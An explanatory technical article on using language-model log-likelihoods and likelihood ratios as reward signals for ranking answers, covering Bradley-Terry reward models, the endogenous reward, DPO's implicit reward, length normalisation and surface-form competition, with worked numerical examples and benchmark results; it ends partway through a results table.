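# Response Log-Likelihoods as Rewards: How Language Model Probabilities Rank Answers Without a Scalar Head

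## How a language model's probabilities become a score for an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. By going through a finished answer piece by piece, it can also give a probability for the whole answer. Researchers rank answers by this probability or by one of several scores built from it. These scores matter because most chatbots are trained partly with a second model, the reward model, that grades their answers. Developers usually make a reward model by attaching an extra output to a language model and training it on human judgements. A score taken directly from the probabilities needs no extra output, and some versions need no human judgements either. How well the score ranks answers depends a good deal on which probability researchers use.

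### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole common words, all drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word could well be "blue" or "clear" but is very unlikely to be "refrigerator", and the distribution expresses these likelihoods as numbers.

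Each of those numbers is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. It is written P(blue | text so far), where the bar means "given". The probability depends on the text after the bar. For example, "blue" is unlikely to follow "The capital of Australia is".

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, split the computation into two parts. A neural network first turns the text so far into a hidden representation, which is just a long list of numbers. The unembedding matrix, a table of weights, then converts this list into one raw score per vocabulary token, and a function named softmax rescales the raw scores into probabilities. (The split is worth remembering, because the standard reward model keeps the network and throws away the matrix.)

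To get from single tokens to a whole response, one uses the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response is "Canberra", a full stop, and the special token that ends a response. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The response log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.69 = −2.30. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable response. If the first token were "Sydney", with probability 0.1, and the other two probabilities stayed the same, the response would have probability 0.02 and log-likelihood −3.91, so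 the Canberra response scores higher by 1.61.

The answer already exists and may come from a person or another model, so the scoring model doesn't need to generate anything. It processes the answer once, and at each position we look up the probability it gave to the token that is actually there.

Jurafsky and Martin explain that practitioners work in logarithms because long products underflow. A thousand tokens at 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁵²³, which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent, but its natural logarithm is about −1,204. The calculation also includes an end token because, without it, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would sum to 1. Each length would then have its own distribution, and comparing a short answer with a long one would make little sense.

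The same textbook illustrates what a likelihood measures with a very simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it. The model's probabilities come from counts in 9,332 sentences that people put to a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. It gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031 and "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019, six times as much. The gap reflects what people asked the system for, not the quality of the food.

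### What a reward model is for

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, higher for better responses. It can rank candidate answers written by a language model, and the top one is then shown to the user (best-of-N sampling) or added to a set of examples for further training (rejection sampling). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that successful uses of rejection sampling have generated 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

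The other main use is in reinforcement learning. The model in training writes an answer, the reward model grades it, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens by an amount that depends on the grade. This is attractive because the reward model can replace human labelers during this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, trained its reward model on human rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Because the reward model can be wrong, the training also subtracted a penalty from the grade when the model's probabilities moved away from those of a reference model, the fixed model from which training started.

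Best-of-N sampling only needs the best answer to have the highest score, by any margin. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the margin, since an answer that scores far above the others produces a bigger update than one that scores slightly above them. So a score could rank answers well and still be a poor reward for training.

### The scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss

The InstructGPT reward model started as a language model that had already learned from human demonstrations. The developers removed its unembedding layer and trained the model to output a single number. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, the reward is

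r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩,

where h is the hidden representation of the prompt and response together, and u is a list of trainable weights of the same length. The angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Most implementations, according to Lambert, take h at the last token, which makes sense for a network that works from left to right, because the last position is the only one that has the whole response behind it. This design is a scalar-head reward model.

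How does one train it? Nobody knows the "correct" reward for a poem, or even for a decent email. People can usually say which of two answers they like better, though, so the data consist of preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected by a judge. The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to numbers. It assumes that every item has some positive strength p, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

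P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the rejected response scores 1 higher. Minimising the average loss makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The model assumes that a judge's preferences can be described by giving each response a single score. No set of scores can fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

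Researchers then test the result by its reward accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of preference pairs not used in training in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half. Random guessing scores 50%. Likelihood ranking accuracy is the same measure computed with plain response log-likelihoods instead of rewards.

Accuracy depends on whose choices the model is meant to match. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so 100% agreement with any one of them would be a strange target. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by favouring tasks where an answer is right or wrong on stated criteria. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the chance score to 25%. The best model in the paper's results, a scalar-head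 model, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter "u".

A reward model with high accuracy may not train a good chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that results could get much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families, even if the reward model had scored well on the benchmark.

### Why a scalar head is optional

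The Bradley-Terry loss and the definition of accuracy only compare the values of r for two responses to the same prompt. Any function that returns one real number for each prompt and response can therefore serve as r, and a language model already provides such a function in the response log-likelihood.

There is also some slack in what the number has to be. Take a reward r(x, y) and add any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

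[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The added term cancels, so the predicted preferences do not change. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two rewards that differ in this way as equivalent. They prove that equivalent rewards also lead to the same best model in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their derivation, the cancellation removes a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which would take a great deal of computation to estimate.

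Log-likelihoods are easier to use as scores when only answers to the same prompt are compared. A question about a capital city has a handful of sensible answers and a request for a poem has an enormous number, so a good poem will have a far lower log-likelihood than a good answer about the capital. The part of that gap that comes from the prompt alone doesn't affect the comparison between two poems written for the same request.

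Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does harm when answers to different prompts compete. Lambert uses a table of made-up rewards for five prompts, with four answers each, to compare two ways of choosing five answers for further training. One takes the best answer to each prompt. The other takes the five highest rewards in the whole table, which selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.5 to every reward for the fifth prompt doesn't change which answer to each prompt is best, but answers to the fifth prompt now take at least three of the five places in the overall list. Anyone who uses a likelihood score to filter a mixed dataset has this problem.

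The argument shows only that a score exists. The number of commas in a response is also a single real number, and it meets every condition in the argument equally well. Justifying likelihoods as rewards requires a reason or a measurement that links the probability of a text to what people think of it.

### Four probabilities to choose from

The probability of an answer is one of several quantities that can be computed from a language model. The scores in the research literature mostly come from four such quantities.

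| Quantity | Score | In the Canberra example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer given the prompt | log P(answer, given prompt) | How probable is "Canberra." after the question? |
| A ratio of two such probabilities | log P₁(answer, given prompt) − log P₂(answer, given prompt) | How much more probable is "Canberra." under a trained model than under its reference model? |
| Another answer given this one | log P(other answer, given prompt and this answer) | After a paragraph of reasoning about Australian cities, how probable is the stored answer "Canberra"? |
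| A verdict given the answers | log P("A", given prompt, both answers and an instruction to judge) | With "Canberra." as answer A and "Sydney." as answer B, how probable is the verdict "A"? |

The probabilities P₁ and P₂ in the ratio can come from two different models, or from one model given two different prompts. When the models are a trained model and its reference model, the ratio multiplied by a constant is the implicit reward.

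*GeneralThinker* (2026) scores by another answer. It keeps the reasoning a model wrote, replaces the model's final answer with the known correct one, and uses the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward for the reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards of this kind partly because they still work for long answers that no program can check. *Reward Auditor* (2025) scores by verdict, defining the reward as the log-probability of the token "A" or "B" after the whole judging prompt. A variant in Razin and colleagues prompts the model about one response at a time and uses the probability of "Yes".

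The scores in the table differ in whether the model predicts the answer under evaluation or conditions on it. With the plain likelihood and the ratio, the model predicts that answer, so every token of it goes into the sum, including the uninformative ones. When the model predicts a stored answer or a verdict instead, the answer under evaluation is part of the context, and its wording affects the score only by changing the probability of the stored answer or verdict.

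The field's terminology is inconsistent, particularly the term "generative reward model". In the narrow sense, it means a model that outputs a verdict. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use it for a language model that predicts "A" or "B" after processing two responses, and *RRC* (2026) similarly contrasts scalar scores with judgements that a model generates as text. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts as generative any reward model that uses next-token prediction to output critiques or token probabilities, a definition broad enough to cover all four rows of the table. The ratio is classified least consistently. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, put it in a separate category, "implicit", while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies it as "discriminative",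 along with the scalar head, because its output is only a number.

This can mislead readers who rely on the label. Wang and colleagues report that their generative reward model beat a scalar-head one on unfamiliar data, but that result concerns verdict tokens and is no evidence that the log-likelihood of the answer itself would have done the same.

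## The probability of an answer given its prompt

The simplest score is the unmodified log-likelihood of the response. Evaluators have long used it to grade language models on multiple-choice tests. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a program computes the log-likelihood of each option given the question and counts the option with the highest value as the model's choice. The same procedure can rank two chatbot answers, but length matters much more there because chatbot answers run from a sentence to several pages, while test options are often only a few words.

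### Longer answers have lower totals

A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only lower an answer's total or leave it unchanged. An answer with 10 tokens that average −0.5 each totals −5, while one with 40 tokens that average −0.3 totals −12. The shorter answer ranks higher, although the longer one's tokens were easier to predict on average. Biderman and colleagues warn that ranking by raw totals may often amount to picking the shortest option.

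The usual fix is the length-normalised log-likelihood, which divides the total by the number of tokens. This reverses the ranking, because −0.3 beats −0.5.

Tokens are an odd unit of length, though. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often chops a rare name into several pieces. Once the first pieces of the name are there, the model can predict the rest almost perfectly, so these tokens raise the average without adding much to the answer. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids this, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suppose the 10-token answer takes up 50 bytes, which gives −0.10 per byte. If the 40-token answer is ordinary prose of 200 bytes, it gets −0.06 and still wins. If it is full of chemical names and takes up only 100 bytes, it gets −0.12 and loses. (Bytes have their own oddity: in the standard encoding an English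 letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.)

Adding text that is more predictable than the rest also raises any average. If the 10-token answer gains a polite closing sentence of 10 tokens at −0.1 each, the total drops from −5 to −6 but the average improves from −0.5 to −0.3, even though the answer is no better. Long answers may also have a small advantage because later tokens have more text before them, which makes them easier to predict, as Biderman and colleagues note for whole documents. So choosing between the total and the average partly means choosing how long answers should be, which can't be determined from the model's probabilities.

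A space at the end of the prompt causes a smaller problem. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so when the prompt ends in a space, the first word of the answer is left in a form that was rare in the model's training data. The testing library that Biderman and colleagues maintain moves the space to the start of the answer.

### From logits to rewards

The most developed argument for why a probable answer should be a good one comes from inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and their behaviour is the choice of each next token.

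Many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, so researchers need a further assumption. The maximum-entropy assumption is that the expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for random choices. Such an expert picks better tokens more often, but not every time. This suits text fairly well, since people phrase the same idea in different ways.

The derivation uses three quantities for each position t in the answer:

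- r_t is the reward for the token at that position.
- Q_t, the soft Q-function, is that reward plus everything the expert can expect to collect afterwards, bonuses included.
- V_t is the value of the situation just before the expert chooses the token.

If P_t is the probability of the chosen token and the bonus has a weight of 1, the theory gives three equations:

V_t = log of the sum of exp(Q) over every token in the vocabulary

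log P_t = Q_t − V_t

Q_t = r_t + V_t₊₁

The first two together are just the softmax function, which a language model applies to its raw token scores, the logits. So the formulas match if we read the logit of each token as its Q. We can then solve the third equation for the reward, and use the second to replace Q_t:

r_t = Q_t − V_t₊₁ = log P_t + V_t − V_t₊₁

Now add up the rewards for a whole answer of T tokens. Each V between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. (Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes.) What remains is

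r₁ + … + r_T = (log P₁ + … + log P_T) + V₁ − V_T₊₁.

No reward remains after the last token, so the theory sets V_T₊₁ to zero. V₁, the value before the answer begins, depends only on the prompt. The total reward is therefore the response log-likelihood plus a constant for the prompt, so it ranks whole answers to the same prompt in the same order as their likelihoods.

The Canberra answer from earlier had three tokens with log-probabilities −0.69, −0.92 and −0.69. Suppose the values before them are 12.0, 9.5 and 11.0. The rewards are then 1.81, −2.42 and 10.31, which add up to 9.70, or 12.0 − 2.30. The Sydney answer has a log-likelihood of −3.91, so its total is 8.09 whatever its intermediate values are. The two totals differ by 1.61, as do the two log-likelihoods.

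The individual rewards look strange, such as the 10.31 for the final end token, but their exact values don't mean much. Adding 5 to every logit at the second position leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it raises V₂ by 5, which lowers the first reward by 5 and raises the second by 5. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it determines the difference in total reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not how each total is split among the tokens.

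Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same connection to change how models learn. Their training objective adds a penalty to the ordinary next-token loss, essentially the square of the recovered reward r_t. With this penalty, training also determines the values V, which ordinary next-token training leaves free. In fine-tuning experiments on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, inverse reinforcement learning matched or beat ordinary training on the tasks and produced more varied text. These results are decent evidence that treating next-token training as inverse reinforcement learning is useful for generating text, but they don't establish whether the recovered reward can judge it.

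### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, tried to answer it. They call the recovered reward the endogenous reward, since any model trained on next-token prediction already contains it. They first prove that the best logits for next-token prediction also solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem, because after the substitutions above, both problems maximise the log-likelihood of the training text.

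Their first theorem assumes that the expert has some true reward and writes optimally for it, in the maximum-entropy sense. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one answer beats another, using either the true reward or the endogenous reward. The two probabilities differ by at most Hε/2 (again with a bonus weight of 1), where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context.

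This is a weak guarantee for long answers. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for answers of 500 tokens the theorem is informative only if ε is below 0.004. No language model comes close to that for every token in every context.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the conditions of the proof. This assumption is the bigger issue, because a web crawl also contains advertisements, flame wars and wrong homework. The algebra works just as well for that text, so a model trained on spam has an endogenous reward that scores spam highly. The theorem therefore connects likelihood to the goals of whoever wrote the training text, and to what users want only to the extent that the two agree.

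Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs from chat, mathematics, code and safety, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scoring model. The reward reached an accuracy of 70.2%. When they instead asked the same model whether a response was good and used its "YES" or "NO", accuracy was 64.6%. The best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%.

A tie with the best trained model, without any reward training, is impressive. One complication is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model that its developers had already tuned on preference data. The theory is about models that have only learned to predict the next token, so part of the 70.2% may come from the tuning.

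The tested score was also not the plain log-likelihood. Li and colleagues argue that early tokens influence everything after them, so they multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks with its position. On RM-Bench, the weight starts at 1 and falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03. In a 500-token answer, the first 49 tokens therefore have slightly more total weight than the other 451. With these weights, the values V no longer cancel, so the sum no longer telescopes. In the Canberra example, adding 5 to all the logits at the second position leaves every probability unchanged but lowers the weighted total from 8.48 to 8.13. The benchmark score therefore depends partly on the overall level of the logits at each position, which next-token training does not determine.

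The results also vary a lot by type of question. The endogenous reward got 84.7% on chat, where the strongest trained model overall got 69.5%, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, not far above guessing. RM-Bench has a hard setting in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. There the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about the same as a coin flip, and the "YES" or "NO" verdicts from the same model scored 57.8%. (Several trained reward models also fell below 50% in this setting, so being fooled by style is hardly unique to likelihoods.)

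### Can the prompt say what counts as good?

A natural reply to the worry about spam is that an instruction in the prompt can change which answers are probable. Academic prose, for example, is much more likely after a request for a literature review than after a request for a joke. If the model follows instructions well, one could describe the desired kind of answer in the prompt and rank answers by their probability.

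Li and colleagues tested this with preference pairs from four domains: academic work, business, literature and art, and entertainment. They made four versions of the score, each with a description of one domain placed before the question. Each version did best on its own domain. With the academic description, accuracy was 76.9% on academic pairs and 52.6% on entertainment pairs. With the literature description, it was 63.0% on literature pairs and between 32% and 36% on the other three domains, well below guessing. Changing the description changes the ranking, in some cases enough to reverse it.

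A year later, Zhou and Li (2026) introduced a harder test in *RMGAP*, a benchmark in which only fit to the prompt matters. (Li also led the work on the endogenous reward.) For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the right one. For example, a definition of armed robbery should be terse and formal in a legal document but chatty in a safety workshop for teenagers. No answer is better in general, so a score that consistently favors one style can't succeed.

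The order of the methods reversed, with the same 7-billion-parameter model as before:

| Score | RM-Bench, from Li and colleagues | RMGAP, from Zhou and Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 61.3% |
| "YES" or "NO" verdict by the same model | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The endogenous reward picked the right answer out of all four 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 49% for the best trained model. But it ranked the answers more consistently than the verdict did. Zhou and Li reworded every prompt twice and checked whether each method put the four answers in the same order each time. The endogenous reward did so in more than 44% of cases and the verdict in 35%.

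I think the table shows that an answer's likelihood reflects the prompt, but only weakly. A prompt shifts the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and that shift has to outweigh everything else that makes one text more predictable than another, including its length and vocabulary.

### Average log-likelihood as a training signal

Around the same time, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) arrived at almost the same reward in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, which aims to pass a large model's preferences on to a small one (distillation). They also treat the logits as a soft Q-function and get the log-likelihood plus a constant for the prompt. They then drop the constant and divide by the number of tokens.

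That last step doesn't follow from the derivation. Dividing the full sum of rewards by the length gives the average log-likelihood plus V₁/T, and this extra term differs between answers of different lengths. Dropping V₁ before dividing hides this difference. The theory therefore supports the total log-likelihood as the score, though the average may still be more useful.

In their method, the small model writes four answers to each prompt. The large model scores the answers, and the scores determine a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings. The small model then learns to match these probabilities using its own average log-likelihoods. The probabilities show whether the best answer won narrowly or by a wide margin, which a ranking alone would not.

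Gu and colleagues did not rely on the likelihoods alone. They point out that "pros and cons" and "cons and pros" mean the same thing, but the first gets a higher probability because it is more common in training data. To correct for this, they also showed the large model all four answers as a multiple-choice question and took the log-probability of each answer's letter. The final score weighted the letter's log-probability at 80% and the average log-likelihood at 20%.

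An experiment tested the likelihood reward with and without the correction on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline and the win rate is adjusted for length. The small model, with 2 billion parameters, started at 39.5%. Distillation with the average log-likelihood alone raised this to 41.6%, while the mixture of likelihood and correction raised it to 49.6%. Ordinary distillation, in which the small model copies the large one's next-token probabilities, reached 41.7%. The likelihood reward therefore did about as well as plain copying, which makes sense if it mostly conveys what the large model would have written. Gu and colleagues suggest dropping the likelihood when saving computation matters more than the last bit of performance.

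### Probable text and good text

Like the restaurant sentences earlier, the "pros and cons" example shows that likelihood measures how typical a text is of the training data, and quality is only one of the things that make a text typical. Clichés get high likelihoods because people use them often. A correct proof can have a surprising step that makes it worth reading, but the model gives that step a low probability.

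If this only adds noise, the most probable answers may still be among the best. A second theorem by Li and colleagues seems to support that possibility but doesn't settle it. The theorem compares a model that imitates the expert with one that maximises the endogenous reward. The bound on how far the imitator can fall short grows with the square of the answer's length, because an early mistake can put the model in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes. For the reward maximiser, the bound grows only in proportion to length. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't show which model is actually better.

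It helps to ask what the reward maximiser would write. For a given prompt, the total reward is the log-likelihood plus a constant. The way to get the most of it is to produce the single most probable answer every time. (In their own experiment Li and colleagues used the weights that favour early tokens and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.)

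In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) let the language model GPT-2 continue passages with beam search, which looks for continuations with a high total probability. The output was bland and often got stuck repeating the same phrase. Text written by people had a lower probability under the model, and its probability rose and fell sharply from one token to the next. They also found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives a higher probability to another repeat.

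Suppose a response repeats a 12-token sentence ten times, and the sentence's log-probability averages −2.0 per token the first time, −0.5 the second time, and −0.05 in each of the eight further copies. The whole response averages −0.29 per token and totals about −35. A thoughtful paragraph of the same length at −2.0 per token totals −240. The repetitive response scores much higher on both measures, so length normalisation does not fix the problem.

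The most probable text is so unlike normal text because it lacks the mildly surprising choices that every normal sentence contains. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is much less probable, with a log-probability of −67, but there are so many of these sequences that in practice we see something like them and never see 100 heads.

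Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) built on this idea in *On the Probability–Quality Paradox in Language Generation*, proposing that good text has a log-probability close to the average for natural text, and that people dislike text that is much more or much less predictable than that. Human ratings from several tasks gave this preliminary support, as highly rated texts were closer to the average than chance would predict. If this is right, a good score should peak near the average and fall on either side, whereas the log-likelihood keeps rising as text becomes more predictable.

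This objection is weaker for ordinary preference pairs. Both answers usually come from people or from models that sample with some randomness, so endless loops are rare, and the likelihood only has to rank two fairly normal texts. The risk grows when we search through many candidates for the highest score, because that search selects for extreme cases.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LC-ERD* that, in mathematical reasoning, the endogenous reward reflects statistical likelihood and does not measure whether each step follows from the last. They call this "mimetic bias". A wrong step can score well if it resembles many steps in the training data. Their alternative samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps those that pass a check on the final result, and penalises a model for moving away from what the remaining solutions have in common.

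On the MATH benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% before training, 53.9% after training with the endogenous reward, and 65.2% after training with the alternative. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the alternative's check on final results adds information about correctness that the endogenous reward lacks. Chen and colleagues also report much higher "logic consistency" for their method, but they measure it as agreement with the method's own consensus, so it is weak evidence. Their reward also still includes each token's log-probability as a term. Their results suggest that likelihood is a useful but incomplete signal for reasoning, a milder conclusion than the one they draw.

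### Many wordings of one answer

Ranking answers by likelihood can put a wrong answer first even if the model has learned the right one and doesn't assign extra probability to clichés. This is because the model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and many strings can express the same answer.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to Canberra as the capital of Australia and 20% to Sydney. The Canberra probability is split evenly among 20 wordings, from a single word to a full sentence, and the Sydney probability is split evenly between two. Each Canberra wording then has a probability of 4% and a log-likelihood of −3.22, while each Sydney wording has a probability of 10% and a log-likelihood of −2.30. Ranking the wordings by log-likelihood puts Sydney first, although the model assigns Canberra four times the total probability.

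Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. In their simplest example, "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even where either would be correct. If a test lists only one of them as an option, the model still assigns part of that probability to the other. They correct for this by comparing the option's probability with and without the question, a form of pointwise mutual information.

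In principle, the solution is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. That might be feasible for a one-word answer, but a paragraph has far too many possible wordings to list, and we would also need a way to decide which ones mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues call this second difficulty the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models, since the best tools for judging whether two sentences are equivalent are the models being evaluated.

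The effect gets worse as answers make more points. If each point has 20 equally good wordings, choosing one of them lowers the log-likelihood by log 20, or about 3.0. An answer with three such points scores 9.0 lower than an answer whose wording is fixed, such as a stock refusal. This could help explain the endogenous reward's high score of 91.2% on the safety questions in RM-Bench. It can't be the full explanation, because Zhou and Li removed standard refusals from their benchmark and safety was still the endogenous reward's best domain there.

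One way to avoid the competition among wordings is to label the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters, so that every option has exactly one wording. Biderman and colleagues tested several models with both methods on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions that almost always have four options. Mixtral-8x7B got 56.7% right when scored on the text of the options and 81.3% when scored on the letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%. Two weaker models did worse with letters, with GPT-NeoX-20B falling from 38.0% to 26.6% and Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing would give.

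Scoring answers by the likelihood of their text revealed some knowledge that the weaker models' letter choices did not, but it missed much of the stronger models' knowledge. Competition between wordings probably explains only part of the gap between the two methods in the stronger models. Listing the options also lets a model compare them before it answers, which it can't do when it scores each text separately.

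## The ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer

Almost any language model gives a cliché a high log-likelihood and a rare chemical name a low one. If we score the same answer with two models and subtract one log-likelihood from the other, much of this shared effect cancels. The difference measures how much more probable the answer is under one model than under the other. When developers made one model by training the other on human preferences, a much higher log-likelihood under the trained model suggests that the training favoured answers like this one.

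A mathematical argument also supports this score. It starts from the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model during reinforcement learning.

### Turning the penalty into a reward

For a given prompt x, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

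The best possible model has a simple formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y) / β), which grows with the answer's reward, and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

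Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

This equation also shows why π* is the best model. Substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second term is smallest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can only answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. The rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The factors are then e² = 7.39 and 1, which turn the two probabilities into 1.48 and 0.80. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, so the best model answers "Canberra" 65% of the time. (With β = 5 it would do so only 23% of the time.)

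We can also recover the rewards from the probabilities. The log-ratios are log(0.65/0.20) = 1.18 and log(0.35/0.80) = −0.82. Multiplying them by β gives 0.59 and −0.41, and adding β log Z = 0.41 gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

Nobody can compute Z for real answers, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. In the example, 0.59 and −0.41 differ by 1, just as the original rewards do. Dropping Z leaves the implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

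### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues merged reward modelling and reinforcement learning into a single stage by putting the implicit reward straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Minimising this loss is called Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The model trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't have to write any answers during training. It starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The trained model can write answers, and it can also score them when used with its reference model. Razin and colleagues found that these scores often generalise worse than those of a scalar head.

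The derivation assumes an optimum that real training never quite reaches. It still applies in one sense, because any trained model would be optimal for its own implicit reward. Researchers have to measure whether that reward agrees with the judges.

### When the ratio and the likelihood disagree

Consider two answers to the same prompt, with log-likelihoods before and after DPO training with β = 0.1:

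| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 | −20 | −18 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | −12 | −13 | −1 | −0.1 |

Under the trained model, the log-probability of answer 2 is still 5 higher than that of answer 1, so answer 2 is about 150 times as probable. But the implicit reward is 0.3 higher for answer 1, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 57% chance that a judge prefers answer 1.

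We can use the likelihood to see which answer the model would write more often, and the ratio to see which answer became relatively more probable during training. If the judges chose answer 1, this pair counts as an error in likelihood ranking accuracy but a success in reward accuracy.

Answer 1 can have a lead of 0.3 even if it becomes less probable. Suppose its log-probability falls from −20 to −22, and answer 2's falls from −12 to −17. The implicit rewards are now −0.2 and −0.5, so the lead and the loss are the same as before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability like this. Since all probabilities add up to 1, the probability they lose goes to other responses, which judges may never have seen.

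### How well tuned models rank by likelihood

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested openly available models to see whether preference training makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, as many people expected. The main comparison used the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people voted on each pair. The paper also calculated an idealised accuracy, the accuracy that perfect training on perfect preference data would produce.

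| Model | Raw likelihood | Length-normalised | Idealised, raw (median) | Idealised, length-normalised (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
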